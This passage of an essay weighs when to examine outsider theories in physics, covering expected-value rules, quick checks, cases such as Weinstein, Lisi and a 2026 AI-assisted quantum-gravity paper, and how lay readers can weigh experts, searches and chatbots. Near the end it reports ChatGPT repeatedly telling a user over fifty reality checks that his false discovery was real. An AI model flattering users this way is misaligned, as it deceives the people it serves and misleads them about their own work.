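Good showed that looking at free evidence before acting has at least as high an expected value as acting at once. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If every American state adopts the tax regime that gives its own residents the highest total income, the national total can't be lower than if all the states had shared one regime. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had reached Good's result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

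Examining a theory is worth nothing to a person if no result would change what they do. For example, a lay reader gains nothing by examining a manuscript if they would side with the physicists whatever they found in it.

Very little evidence is free in Good's sense, because getting it usually takes time or means missing other opportunities. Ahmed and Salow also stress that looking is better only on average. Evidence can sometimes mislead a careful person, but that is not a reason to avoid looking.

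A person has a reason not to look if they know beforehand that looking will mislead them. In one of Ahmed and Salow's examples, a clock face has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. So whether the number is odd or even, looking makes you think it is probably the other. Suppose someone sells you bets on odd or even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. If you look first, you will buy the losing bet every time, so you should refuse to look even though looking is free.

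You can't correct for this, because you can't tell from the glance exactly which three numbers it has left open. Some philosophers deny that evidence can work this way. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz also thinks Good's conclusion is false as stated.

A person who refuses to examine a theory therefore has to argue either that examining it would take too much time or effort, or that doing so would mislead them. The physicist is reading in her own field, so she mostly has to rely on the first argument.

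### Peirce's economy of research

Charles Sanders Peirce put research costs into a mathematical model in a short note of 1879. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes the note as the first known use of modern economic techniques on a problem about scientific knowledge. The note appeared less than a decade after economists began to analyse choices by their marginal costs and benefits, meaning those of doing a little more. Wible (1994) suggests in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* that it may even have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

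Peirce also explained the idea without mathematics, in a passage reprinted online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004). As information on a subject becomes fuller and more precise, each addition is worth less and costs more. At some point it is no longer worth continuing, and some subjects are not worth starting. A researcher with several subjects should begin with the most rewarding one and move to the next once that would be at least as rewarding as continuing. This suggests that ten minutes with the manuscript could be worthwhile for the physicist even if ten hours would not be.

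In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce advised testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quick one seems a good deal less likely. He also recommended starting with simple hypotheses, because their consequences are easy to work out and scientists can therefore eliminate the wrong ones "at less expense" (in a text posted online as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, 2013).

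Peirce distrusted judgements of how likely a hypothesis is, because he thought most of them were subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases. To a man who claimed to turn lead into gold, he would say, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Even then, he said, the low likelihood mattered only because it made testing the claim a poor use of resources.

Peirce added that testing a hypothesis "commits us to nothing" and only puts it on the list of cases to try. Larry Laudan later drew the same distinction, between accepting a theory and pursuing it.

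Cabrera, a philosopher, argues that both sides of the dispute over string theory confuse evidence that the theory is true with reasons to work on it. String theorists treat particles as tiny vibrating strings, and they have worked for decades without a decisive experimental test. Critics accuse them of betraying the scientific method, while some defenders reply that science needs a broader idea of method. It would be the same mistake to think that the physicist, by giving the stranger's manuscript ten minutes, concedes that it has a serious chance of being true.

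### The break-even rule

Suppose that the physicist will keep using relativity unless an examination changes her mind. Let p be the chance that the theory is true, d the chance that her examination would show this if it is true, V the value of finding out, and c the cost of examining it. She can measure V and c in hours of research time. With probability p × d, the theory is true and she finds out, which gains her V. Otherwise she gains nothing. She pays c either way, so examining the theory is worthwhile on average if

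p × d × V > c

This assumes that she would never believe a false theory. If there is a chance f that she would, and doing so would lose her L hours, she should add (1 − p) × f × L to the right side. A careful specialist can probably leave this term out, but for an easily persuaded reader it might be larger than c.

Suppose p is one in a million, d is 0.5, and a true theory would be worth 1,000,000 hours, or about 500 years of one person's full-time work. A quick reading of the 200 pages takes ten hours. The expected return is

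0.000001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0.5 hours

so the physicist would spend ten hours to gain half an hour.

She can do better with a first check, a short and cheap test that decides whether to go on. Suppose it takes ten minutes, 90% of true theories pass it, and only 1% of false ones do. If she reads only the manuscripts that pass, then for each one she receives, on average,

return: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 hours

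cost: 1/6 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.27 hours

The check is worth doing because it keeps most of the benefit and avoids nearly all of the reading. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 90, so it raises the credence a theory deserves, p, from one in a million to about 9 in 100,000. The ten-hour reading is then worth about 45 hours.

At a prior of one in ten million, the check takes about sixteen minutes and its expected benefit is worth less than three, so she should delete the email without opening the attachment. The table shows how the best choice changes with p.

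| Chance that the theory is true | Return from reading at once (cost: 10 hours) | Return from checking first (cost: about 0.27 hours) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours | 450 hours | Read at once |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 hours | 4.5 hours | Check first |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 hours | 0.45 hours | Check first |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05 hours | 0.045 hours | Do neither |

When p is 1 in 1,000, the check loses more time than it saves. It saves almost ten hours of reading per theory checked, but it also rejects a tenth of the true theories, which loses an average of 50 hours per theory checked. With these figures, she should skip the check whenever p is above about 1 in 5,000.

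### Guessed inputs and enormous promises

The top row of the table uses a prior of 1 in 1,000, which is the prior that track records could support. On these figures, the physicist should read the manuscript rather than delete the email. That changes if the theory conflicts with well-tested physics or makes unusually many doubtful claims, because p is then much lower. She may also have set V too high, since it should measure only the difference that her own reading makes. If another physicist would recognise the theory a year later anyway, she brings the discovery forward by only a year. And d may be too high, because evidence that makes a one-in-a-million theory probable needs a likelihood ratio of more than a million. A good first reading would more likely show only that her colleagues should look too.

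All four inputs are guesses. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* makes this criticism of models that calculate the expected value of pursuing a hypothesis. The models take the numbers as given, but philosophers who study when a hypothesis is worth pursuing mostly want to know where the numbers come from. Ease of testing and novelty also matter in the paper's account, but these models can include them only as part of the estimated value.

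Small errors in the guesses can change whether the check is worthwhile. Nobody can tell from a covering letter whether a theory's chance of being right is one in a million or one in ten million, but the check is worthwhile only at the higher chance. The assumption that 1% of false theories pass the check matters just as much. At one in a million, the check is no longer worthwhile if more than about 3% of them pass.

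It may be easier to use the rule in reverse and start from the break-even priors. With V at a million hours and d at 0.5, reading at once breaks even at a prior of 1 in 50,000, and checking first breaks even at about 1 in 1.7 million. The physicist can ask whether the manuscript's prior is clearly above or below those levels without choosing an exact figure. If it is close to break-even, she loses little either way.

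The rule also leaves out what she could gain from a false theory. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such manuscripts contains an idea worth 1,000 hours to someone, and she has an even chance of spotting it. That adds only half an hour to the expected return, still far short of ten hours. She could gain more by showing that a famous theory fails. If 1,000 physicists were each about to spend an hour on a widely shared paper, a public assessment that let half of them skip it would save 500 hours. Assessing a manuscript that nobody else has received would save no one else's time.

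An author may try to get a theory read by promising more. Suppose the author claims in a covering note that the theory will provide unlimited free energy, and values this at a billion hours. With p still at one in a million, the expected return from a ten-hour reading is now 500 hours. If that were enough to justify the reading, any author could get a theory read by claiming a large enough benefit. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

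But p should usually fall as the claims get bigger. If the larger promise depends on ten more even-chance claims, p again falls about a thousandfold, which cancels the increase in V. A large promise is also no evidence for a theory, because people can make one just as easily for a false theory. If every manuscript in the Berkeley cabinet promises a revolution, the promise doesn't help the physicist choose among them. She should estimate V herself, from what would follow if the theory were true. A large V is a good reason to spend ten minutes on a first check.

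### Four first checks

A good first check is quick, and false theories fail it far more often than true ones. The outward signs of a crank take seconds to notice, but a chatbot can remove them, so checking something about the content is better. Four questions work for most sweeping theories in physics.

*Is there a complete written theory?* Other people need definitions, equations and derivations in enough detail to repeat the calculations. Without them, no examination could show that the theory is true, so d is zero and reading it isn't worthwhile, however high p and V are. Failing this check is only a reason to wait, since the author may write the theory down later. Passing it is weaker evidence in a theory's favor than it used to be, because a language model can produce 200 pages of equations in an afternoon.

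*Does it recover known results?* A replacement for relativity has to give almost the same answers wherever relativity has passed precise tests. Einstein's own theory recovered Newton's results in this way, because its equations reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. The physicist can search the manuscript for a similar calculation, such as one that gives the orbit of Mercury. If the author only asserts that the known results follow, she can ask about that first.

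*Does it address the known obstacles?* In an old field, specialists know where earlier attempts failed. Sean Carroll's test for papers that do without dark matter relies on this knowledge, as does the requirement that a proof about P and NP show how it gets around the known barriers. This may be the best check for separating theories worth reading from the rest, but it requires a specialist or a published list of obstacles.

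*Does it predict anything new?* In his 1903 lecture, Peirce said that nobody should accept a hypothesis that makes no verifiable predictions, except as a convenient way of thinking. A definite prediction also lets an experimenter test the theory without following the derivation. Failing this check counts less against a theory of quantum gravity than against most others, because the effects such theories describe are usually far too small to measure.

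The order of the checks affects how long they take. Suppose that looking for a complete theory takes one minute and rejects 20% of manuscripts, while looking for known results takes five minutes and rejects 60%. If the results are independent, doing the one-minute check first takes 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 minutes on average, and the other order takes 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.4 minutes. In general, the physicist should start with the check that takes the least time per manuscript rejected. Duerr and Fischer hold that some early success with the evidence can justify pursuing an idea further, so she has reason to spend a little more time on a theory after each check it passes.

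### Eric Weinstein's theory without a paper

In May 2013 the Guardian publicised a unified theory by Eric Weinstein, who had a doctorate in mathematical physics from Harvard and had left academia for finance about twenty years earlier. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who had invited him to lecture on it at Oxford, wrote in the newspaper that the theory might solve several of the biggest problems in physics, including dark matter and dark energy.

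The theory failed the first check. Jennifer Ouellette, in Scientific American's *Dear Guardian*, objected that physicists couldn't evaluate the claims because there was no technical paper, not even a rough draft. The physicist Ted Bunn, in *Maybe Eric Weinstein is the next Einstein, but I doubt it* (2013), said a paper on a public preprint server would have been enough, even without peer review.

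Neither concluded that the theory was false. Ouellette doubted Weinstein's claims but thought his peers should evaluate them once he had written a paper. The theoretical physicist David Kaplan considered Weinstein serious and his theory coherent. The physicist Jim al-Khalili worried that the claims were "simply too grand" and would have preferred one modest prediction that experimenters could test. Under the rule, a smaller claim would have lowered V but could have raised p and d by much more.

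Even without a paper, a limited check against known results was possible. The cosmologist Richard Easther noticed from du Sautoy's article that dark energy changed over time in the theory, while observations at the time fit a constant value. Easther didn't treat this as a refutation, because he hadn't seen the details. His caution looks wise now, since the DESI galaxy survey reported hints in 2024 and 2025 that dark energy may be changing.

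Critics examined the theory properly only after Weinstein put a recording of the lecture online in 2020. In February 2021 the mathematician Timothy Nguyen and a pseudonymous co-author published a technical response. They argued that a central operator in the theory depended on a mathematical identification that exists only if one switches to complex numbers, and that switching causes further problems. They also argued that the theory had an anomaly, a kind of inconsistency that can appear when physicists turn a classical theory into a quantum one. Weinstein released a written draft that April. Nobody could have found these faults from the newspaper coverage, and finding them in the lecture took specialists who could reconstruct the mathematics.

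### Garrett Lisi's E8 theory

In November 2007, Garrett Lisi posted a paper called *An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything*. In it, he tried to fit gravity, the other forces and all the known particles into E8, a mathematical group of symmetries with 248 dimensions.

The paper did less well on the other checks. Particles of matter come in three generations. The electron, for example, has two heavier counterparts, the muon and the tau. Lisi had a definite proposal for one generation, but he acknowledged that his proposal for the other two was tentative, so he hadn't yet accounted for what physicists already knew. His theory allowed for about twenty undiscovered particles, but he couldn't yet calculate their masses, which made the prediction hard to test.

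After skimming Lisi's paper, the physicist who wrote for First Things looked up the views of people who had read it more closely. They too thought Lisi had no consistent theory. Checking their views was a sensible use of a few minutes, but it couldn't show whether someone might repair the theory.

The physicist Jacques Distler and the mathematician Skip Garibaldi answered that question in 2009 with a proof that covers a whole family of theories, including Lisi's. They considered every way of fitting gravity and the known forces into E8 that met certain conditions, and showed that none can include all three generations. Even a single generation comes with a mirror set of particles of the opposite handedness. Physicists have never seen such particles, and the weak nuclear force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed ones, so a realistic theory has to explain why the mirror set is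 missing.

Lisi replied that Distler and Garibaldi had made unnecessary assumptions about how the particles must fit. The dispute was therefore about the conditions of the theorem, which only someone who knew the mathematics could judge. Still, the proof was more useful than another quick rejection, because anyone hoping to improve on Lisi's idea could learn from it which repairs would fail.

### The quantum-gravity paper of November 2026

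*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), the Stanford paper that Jonathan Oppenheim rejected after a short examination, was harder to dismiss than either of these because Chandrasekaran was writing in his own field. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (Zhang [张], 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI provided the computing power.

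Chandrasekaran's paper has 83 pages of definitions and derivations, so it passes the check for a complete written theory. It concerns a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that a signal from one event can reach and still influence a later event. Chandrasekaran describes gravity by its behaviour along the light rays that bound this region, solves the equations that restrict that behaviour, and turns the remaining quantities into quantum operators. He claims that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. He also claims to derive Einstein's equations as an approximation, and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic states the black hole could be in.

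Oppenheim read beyond the abstract, which suggests that the theory recovers known results, to check how it gets them. He asked whether Chandrasekaran counts microscopic states to find the entropy, and found that Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect argument. That argument depends on the claim that the region has finitely many states, and Oppenheim thought the proof of this claim was circular. He also asked whether the theory has the central symmetry of general relativity, which makes physics independent of the coordinates used to label points in spacetime. Chandrasekaran imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all his axioms. Oppenheim then asked whether the theory reduces to general relativity, and found that the argument relies on an operator that the paper never constructs.

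Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles in the literature and compare the paper with each. They listed 21 and judged that Chandrasekaran solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hadn't verified every detail, but he knew the field well enough to be confident that the paper's main claims were not established. He thought its classical part looked sound. atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), which was based on skimming the paper and then questioning Claude about it, concluded that important issues remained.

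The paper is weak on new predictions. Zhang reports that the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable ones and thought some of the ideas overlapped with earlier work. The mathematician Peter Woit saw no substantial progress. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri disagreed, saying that the paper made some progress without solving quantum gravity, though it might have attracted far less attention before the rise of AI. The three critics' views are compatible on whether the theory is established and differ mainly on whether it is worth pursuing.

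A much closer examination followed within days. Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, dated 29 November, worked through the argument that the region has finitely many states. Part of it joins two halves of the region and adds up a contribution from every independent state. Mogni showed that each contribution lies between some fixed positive number k and 1, so that

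k × number of states ≤ total ≤ number of states

The total is therefore finite exactly when the number of states is finite, so anyone who assumes a finite total has already assumed the conclusion. Oppenheim had suspected this fault after a much shorter look.

Mogni also found a problem that Oppenheim's three questions had not revealed. Chandrasekaran limits the size of the region with a gravitational clock, which measures how far light travels along the boundary before reaching the corner where the two light cones meet. Gravitational waves delay the light, and because of quantum fluctuations, some waves are always present. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni proved that the smallest possible clock reading grows without limit as one describes the waves in finer detail, so eventually no state satisfies the size limit. Chandrasekaran's estimate avoids this only because it keeps the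 level of detail fixed.

Subtracting the unavoidable fluctuations would stop the clock reading from growing, but it would also remove the guarantee that the reading limits the region's area. In another simplified version, the subtraction allows infinitely many states. In the full theory, the waves also interact with one another and with the fluctuating corner, and these effects might cancel the growth, so Mogni doesn't conclude that the full theory fails. Mogni conjectures that they don't cancel it, and says the question could be decided by calculating whether a particular quantum effect of the waves vanishes over shorter and shorter distances. Chandrasekaran could disprove the conjecture by exhibiting one state in which the waves cause a finite delay.

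## What can a reader do who cannot check the details?

Oppenheim and Mogni found faults in the quantum-gravity paper because they knew the subject. A lay reader could spend a month on the same 83 pages without learning whether the operator Oppenheim looked for was missing, or why it mattered. People who advise studying the details assume the reader can tell a sound technical argument from an unsound one. For anyone who can't, finding a theory convincing is almost no evidence that it is true. But lay readers still hear about such theories from newspapers or friends, and have to form some view of them.

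### Epistemic learned helplessness

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found that he couldn't rely on his own judgement of arguments about ancient history. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he describes reading *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient chronology. The book seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had ever fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and for several more rounds he agreed with whichever side he had read last.

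Alexander escaped by reading other authors with equally strange theories. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their conclusions contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed without weighing the arguments himself. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up once repeated efforts have failed.

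Other readers can test themselves in the same way. Suppose someone reads ten mutually incompatible theories and finds eight of them convincing. At most one of the ten is true, so this reader was convinced by at least seven of nine false theories, or about 78%. Even if a true theory were certain to convince them, it would be at most about 1.3 times as likely to do so as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.78). Ten theories are a small sample, but a reader with this result has good reason to distrust their judgment if an eleventh convinces them that relativity is wrong.

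Alexander defends his policy with Bayes's rule. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. (Fantl reached a similar conclusion about amateurs with a different argument.) But Alexander also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. His argument doesn't support this, because if he keeps a prior of one in a thousand, he still admits a small possibility.

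The policy also keeps people believing whatever they happened to believe first. Alexander thinks most people defend themselves against clever talkers by rejecting anything that sounds weird, and he points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

### Huemer's three strategies

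In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer gave a more general argument for relying on experts. He considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy but would rather have no belief than a false one. This person could adopt the view most experts hold (Huemer calls this credulity), suspend judgement at once, or assess the arguments themselves and give no weight to who believes what. Huemer thinks assessing the arguments is almost never the best of the three, though philosophy teachers usually recommend it.

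He compares the choice to owning two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Nobody who could use only one would pick the less accurate device, even if it were their own eyes. When experts agree, someone who thinks the matter through gains nothing by reaching the same conclusion and is probably wrong if they reach a different one. When experts disagree, people with more knowledge and time have failed to settle the question, so an amateur's answer deserves little trust.

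A reader might consult the experts and then adjust the answer to reflect their own judgement. Suppose the experts' consensus is right 95% of the time and the reader's judgement is right 60% of the time, independently of the experts. If the reader disagrees with the experts, the probability that the experts are right falls only from 95% to about 93%. Huemer adds that real people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, so adjusting could easily leave them worse off.

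He also gives an example aimed at teachers of critical thinking. A student who has passed a critical thinking course tells a professor that, after thorough study, he has concluded that moral statements don't describe facts at all. The professor would be unlikely to adopt this view on the student's word. But if the student's method is too unreliable for the professor to trust its result, it's hard to see why the student should trust it. The student does know the reasons for his conclusion, which the professor hasn't heard. Still, learning that many others have used the same method and reached different answers should make the student less confident too.

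Experts' consensus about a sweeping theory is usually about the physics it contradicts, because no expert has read the theory. That consensus is enough for a lay reader to disbelieve a theory that gets Mercury's orbit wrong. Experts have no agreed theory of quantum gravity, so Huemer would advise suspending judgement about which theory is right. The reader can still think that any particular theory is probably wrong, because if there are fifty incompatible theories, at most one is true.

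### What deference cannot detect

A reader who defers to experts has to know who the experts are. Velikovsky had admirers, and a reader who mistook them for experts could follow Huemer's advice and come to believe that Venus was once a comet. Critics of Huemer have similarly argued that trusting authorities sensibly already takes some critical thinking.

Deferring also gives a reader no way to notice when a whole field is wrong. Suppose experts agree on 100 questions and are wrong about three of them. A reader who always defers makes three mistakes, while one who judges every question alone and is right 60% of the time makes about 40. Deferring is much better for the reader, but it corrects none of the experts' mistakes. When most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers, patients were sensible to defer to them, but doing so could not have helped anyone discover the bacteria responsible.

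Huemer allows an exception when someone has good reason to think that experts are biased or haven't seriously tried to weigh the arguments. The reader needs evidence that the experts are worse placed than the reader is, not just that they might be biased, since ordinary people might be too. Almost every author of a rejected theory claims to have such evidence, so the exception is only useful to someone who can assess the claim. Alexander is glad that some people never learn helplessness. He says they are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, but that nobody else will find out when something basic is wrong.

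### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, what qualified people think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A lay reader could try all five on the dispute over Chandrasekaran's quantum-gravity paper.

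Most of the arguments are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a lay reader can't tell whether they are true. But a lay reader may be able to tell who is doing better in the debate. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, though a practised debater can give the same impression. A lay reader can watch whether Chandrasekaran answers the charge that the paper assumes what it sets out to prove. Many lay readers could follow the algebra in Mogni's version of that charge, but they can't easily confirm that the paper's argument has the form Mogni describes.

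Counting experts is riskier than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. For two people X and Y who both accept a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X accepts if true) ÷ P(X accepts if false)] × [P(Y accepts if X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y accepts if X does and it is false)]

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second bracket equals 1 and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time in both cases. But if Y would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and only 30% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples the odds that X is right. Y can add evidence without starting from scratch, by checking X's reasons and being ready to reject them.

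None of the specialists who commented on Chandrasekaran's paper thought it had established its main claims, and at least some of their opinions count as separate evidence. Mogni may well have read Oppenheim's criticism first, but then worked through the argument and proved the point, and the proof would have failed if Oppenheim had been mistaken. The comment on atdotde adds less than it seems to, because its author and Oppenheim both relied partly on Claude and could have picked up the same mistake from it.

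Comparing qualifications helps the reader little here, because Chandrasekaran and Oppenheim are both trained physicists. It would help a great deal in a dispute between a physicist and the stranger with the 200-page manuscript.

Interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. In the quantum-gravity dispute, OpenAI supplied the computing power and would benefit if the paper were right. Oppenheim also has an interest, because he has developed a rival theory in which gravity isn't quantum. A careful reader would therefore give extra weight to critics with no theory of their own to defend. It is harder to allow for a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of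 exaggerating results to attract funding.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't now check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Physicists and astronomers have a long public record of this kind, and the stranger has none. That record is much weaker evidence about quantum gravity, where no approach has yet made a distinctive prediction that experimenters have confirmed.

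In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that novices can use this evidence when they most need it. He notes that a well-prepared industry spokesman may out-argue a real expert. Opponents of climate science who can't deny that most experts disagree with them attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer that, a novice would have to know how far the experts' opinions depend on one another and how much dependence is healthy. All scientists rely on colleagues whose work they can't check, and the right amount of reliance varies between fields, so only someone who knows the field can tell when there is too much. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources, but that the criteria won't help someone who trusts the wrong people to begin with.

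This is a serious problem for a reader who already suspects that physicists are hiding the truth. It is less serious for someone who has ordinary trust in physicists and wants to know what to make of a new theory. In the case of the stranger's manuscript, qualifications and track record both favour the physicists so strongly that the reader hardly needs other evidence.

### Reading laterally

When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar website, they leave it almost at once and open new tabs to find out who runs it and what others say about it. Researchers call this lateral reading. According to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), suspect websites fooled professional historians and undergraduates far more often than they fooled fact-checkers. Historians know how to read a document closely, but close reading can fail because a dishonest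 author controls everything in the document.

Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford tested whether schools could teach the skill. Their experiment involved about 500 students in government classes at six high schools in a midwestern city. Half had the usual lessons. The other half also had six 50-minute lessons in which they practised lateral reading and learned to look through a page of search results before clicking. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* explains that the researchers randomised whole classrooms and tested students more than once. By the end of the term, students who took the lessons scored twice as high as before on a test of spotting dubious sites, but they still earned only half of the available points. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, and a reader following Goldman might note that Google benefits when people search more.

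Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, tested two ways of helping people judge scientific claims, with 5,387 participants. Participants saw a Facebook-style post about a scientific topic and rated how valid its claims were, and they were allowed to look things up. Some first saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading and care in choosing search results. Others could double their fee by answering correctly. The money improved accuracy overall, while the pop-up helped only when participants didn't know the source. Most outsiders with sweeping theories are unknown sources, so the pop-up's advice seemed to work in the kind of case they present. The effect of the money suggests that some people were already able to check the claims but hadn't thought it worth the effort.

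Other trials have found only small gains or none. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* reports that Swedish students may find this way of checking hard, especially if they think they are already good at it.

Lateral reading also works only if someone else has written about the source. Anyone who looked up Eric Weinstein's theory in 2013 could have learned within minutes that there was no paper. But someone who looks up the stranger may find only the stranger's own website, and so learn only that nobody has taken up the theory.

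### When searching made people more wrong

Telling people to search without teaching them how can backfire. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021 (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). They picked popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers judge whether each was true. Ordinary participants judged the same articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

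| Experiment | Design | Judgements of false articles | Rise in share rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, one encouraged to search | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in 2, but months after publication | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles on COVID-19 only | 772 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Separate groups, with search results recorded | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

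In the first experiment this was an increase of about a fifth, from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

The fifth experiment suggests an explanation. With participants' consent, a browser extension recorded what Google showed them. False belief rose among people whose results included unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches with the full phrase returned unreliable results, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did. Researchers call such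 gaps data voids. Reliable publishers never use the phrase, so they don't appear in searches for it.

The comparison of search results is correlational, since the researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results. Aslett and colleagues also chose the articles for participants, who might have behaved differently with stories they had come across themselves. Fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had switched, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, so it seems to have made people more trusting in general. Search engines have also changed since 2021.

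In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, searching had the opposite effect. After 104 people looked up the claims in misleading videos, their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The effect presumably depends on what a search for a given claim turns up.

Sweeping theories are likely to create data voids because they often come with invented vocabulary. If the stranger calls the theory "chronoflux unification", a search for that term will return pages by the stranger and any followers, and perhaps a chatbot's summary of the stranger's website. A lay reader will do better to search for the problem in ordinary terms, such as why it is hard to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and then check whether the stranger mentions any of the difficulties physicists describe.

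### Asking a chatbot about your own theory

Like the lay reader, the stranger who wrote the manuscript may be unable to tell whether the equations work. Many such authors now ask a chatbot. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had spent some 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and had come to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and ChatGPT kept telling him that the discovery was real. When he later described it to Google's Gemini, Gemini replied that the chance it was real was close to zero.

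Fifty assurances from one conversation with a chatbot are little stronger as evidence than one, because each reply depends on everything before it, including the earlier praise. Goldman made the same point about gurus and their followers. The value of even one assurance depends on how often the chatbot would say the same about a false theory.

In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered problems from recent mathematics competitions so that the statements to prove were false. GPT-5, the best of the language models they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Guijin Son and colleagues gave models 83 published papers containing errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model found about 21% of these errors, and only about 6% of the errors it reported matched known ones.

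Those models are now more than a year old, and their successors are much better at mathematics. Oppenheim's Claude agents were useful for checking Chandrasekaran's paper against known obstacles, but Oppenheim knew what to ask for. Chandrasekaran, also an expert, had help from GPT-6 Astra, and the finished paper still contained the argument that Oppenheim and Mogni found circular. A strong model can evidently help someone find a fault in a theory or write a faulty one, depending partly on what the user wants.

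Suppose that a chatbot approves of 95% of true theories and, like GPT-5 with the altered problems, 29% of false ones. It is then about 3.3 times as likely to approve of a true theory as a false one, so its approval raises the probability that a theory is true from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300. If a long and friendly conversation raises its approval rate for false theories to 95%, that ratio falls to 1 and its approval is no longer evidence for the theory.

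An author can get a more useful answer by starting a new conversation, preferably with another company's model and with any memory of past chats switched off. Presenting the theory as someone else's work and asking for its most serious faults also helps, because a model that tends to please its user is then less likely to praise it. The author should decide beforehand how many models to ask, and count every answer. If five models each had an independent 30% chance of endorsing a false theory, the chance that at least one would endorse it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Authors could also test a model by giving it several theories they know to be wrong, including some by other amateurs, and counting how many it praises.

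If the theory survives, the author can try to derive a numerical prediction that differs from the accepted theory's, and write it down before looking at the data. Many amateur theories fail this test because their terms are too vague to imply any number. Some respectable theories can't pass it yet either, but an author who has already been misled will easily decide that theirs is one of those. For a purely mathematical claim, the author can use a stricter test by asking a model to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is valid even if the model flatters its user, but the author still has to check that it proves the statement they meant and relies on no extra assumptions.

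### "Very probably false, and I have not checked"

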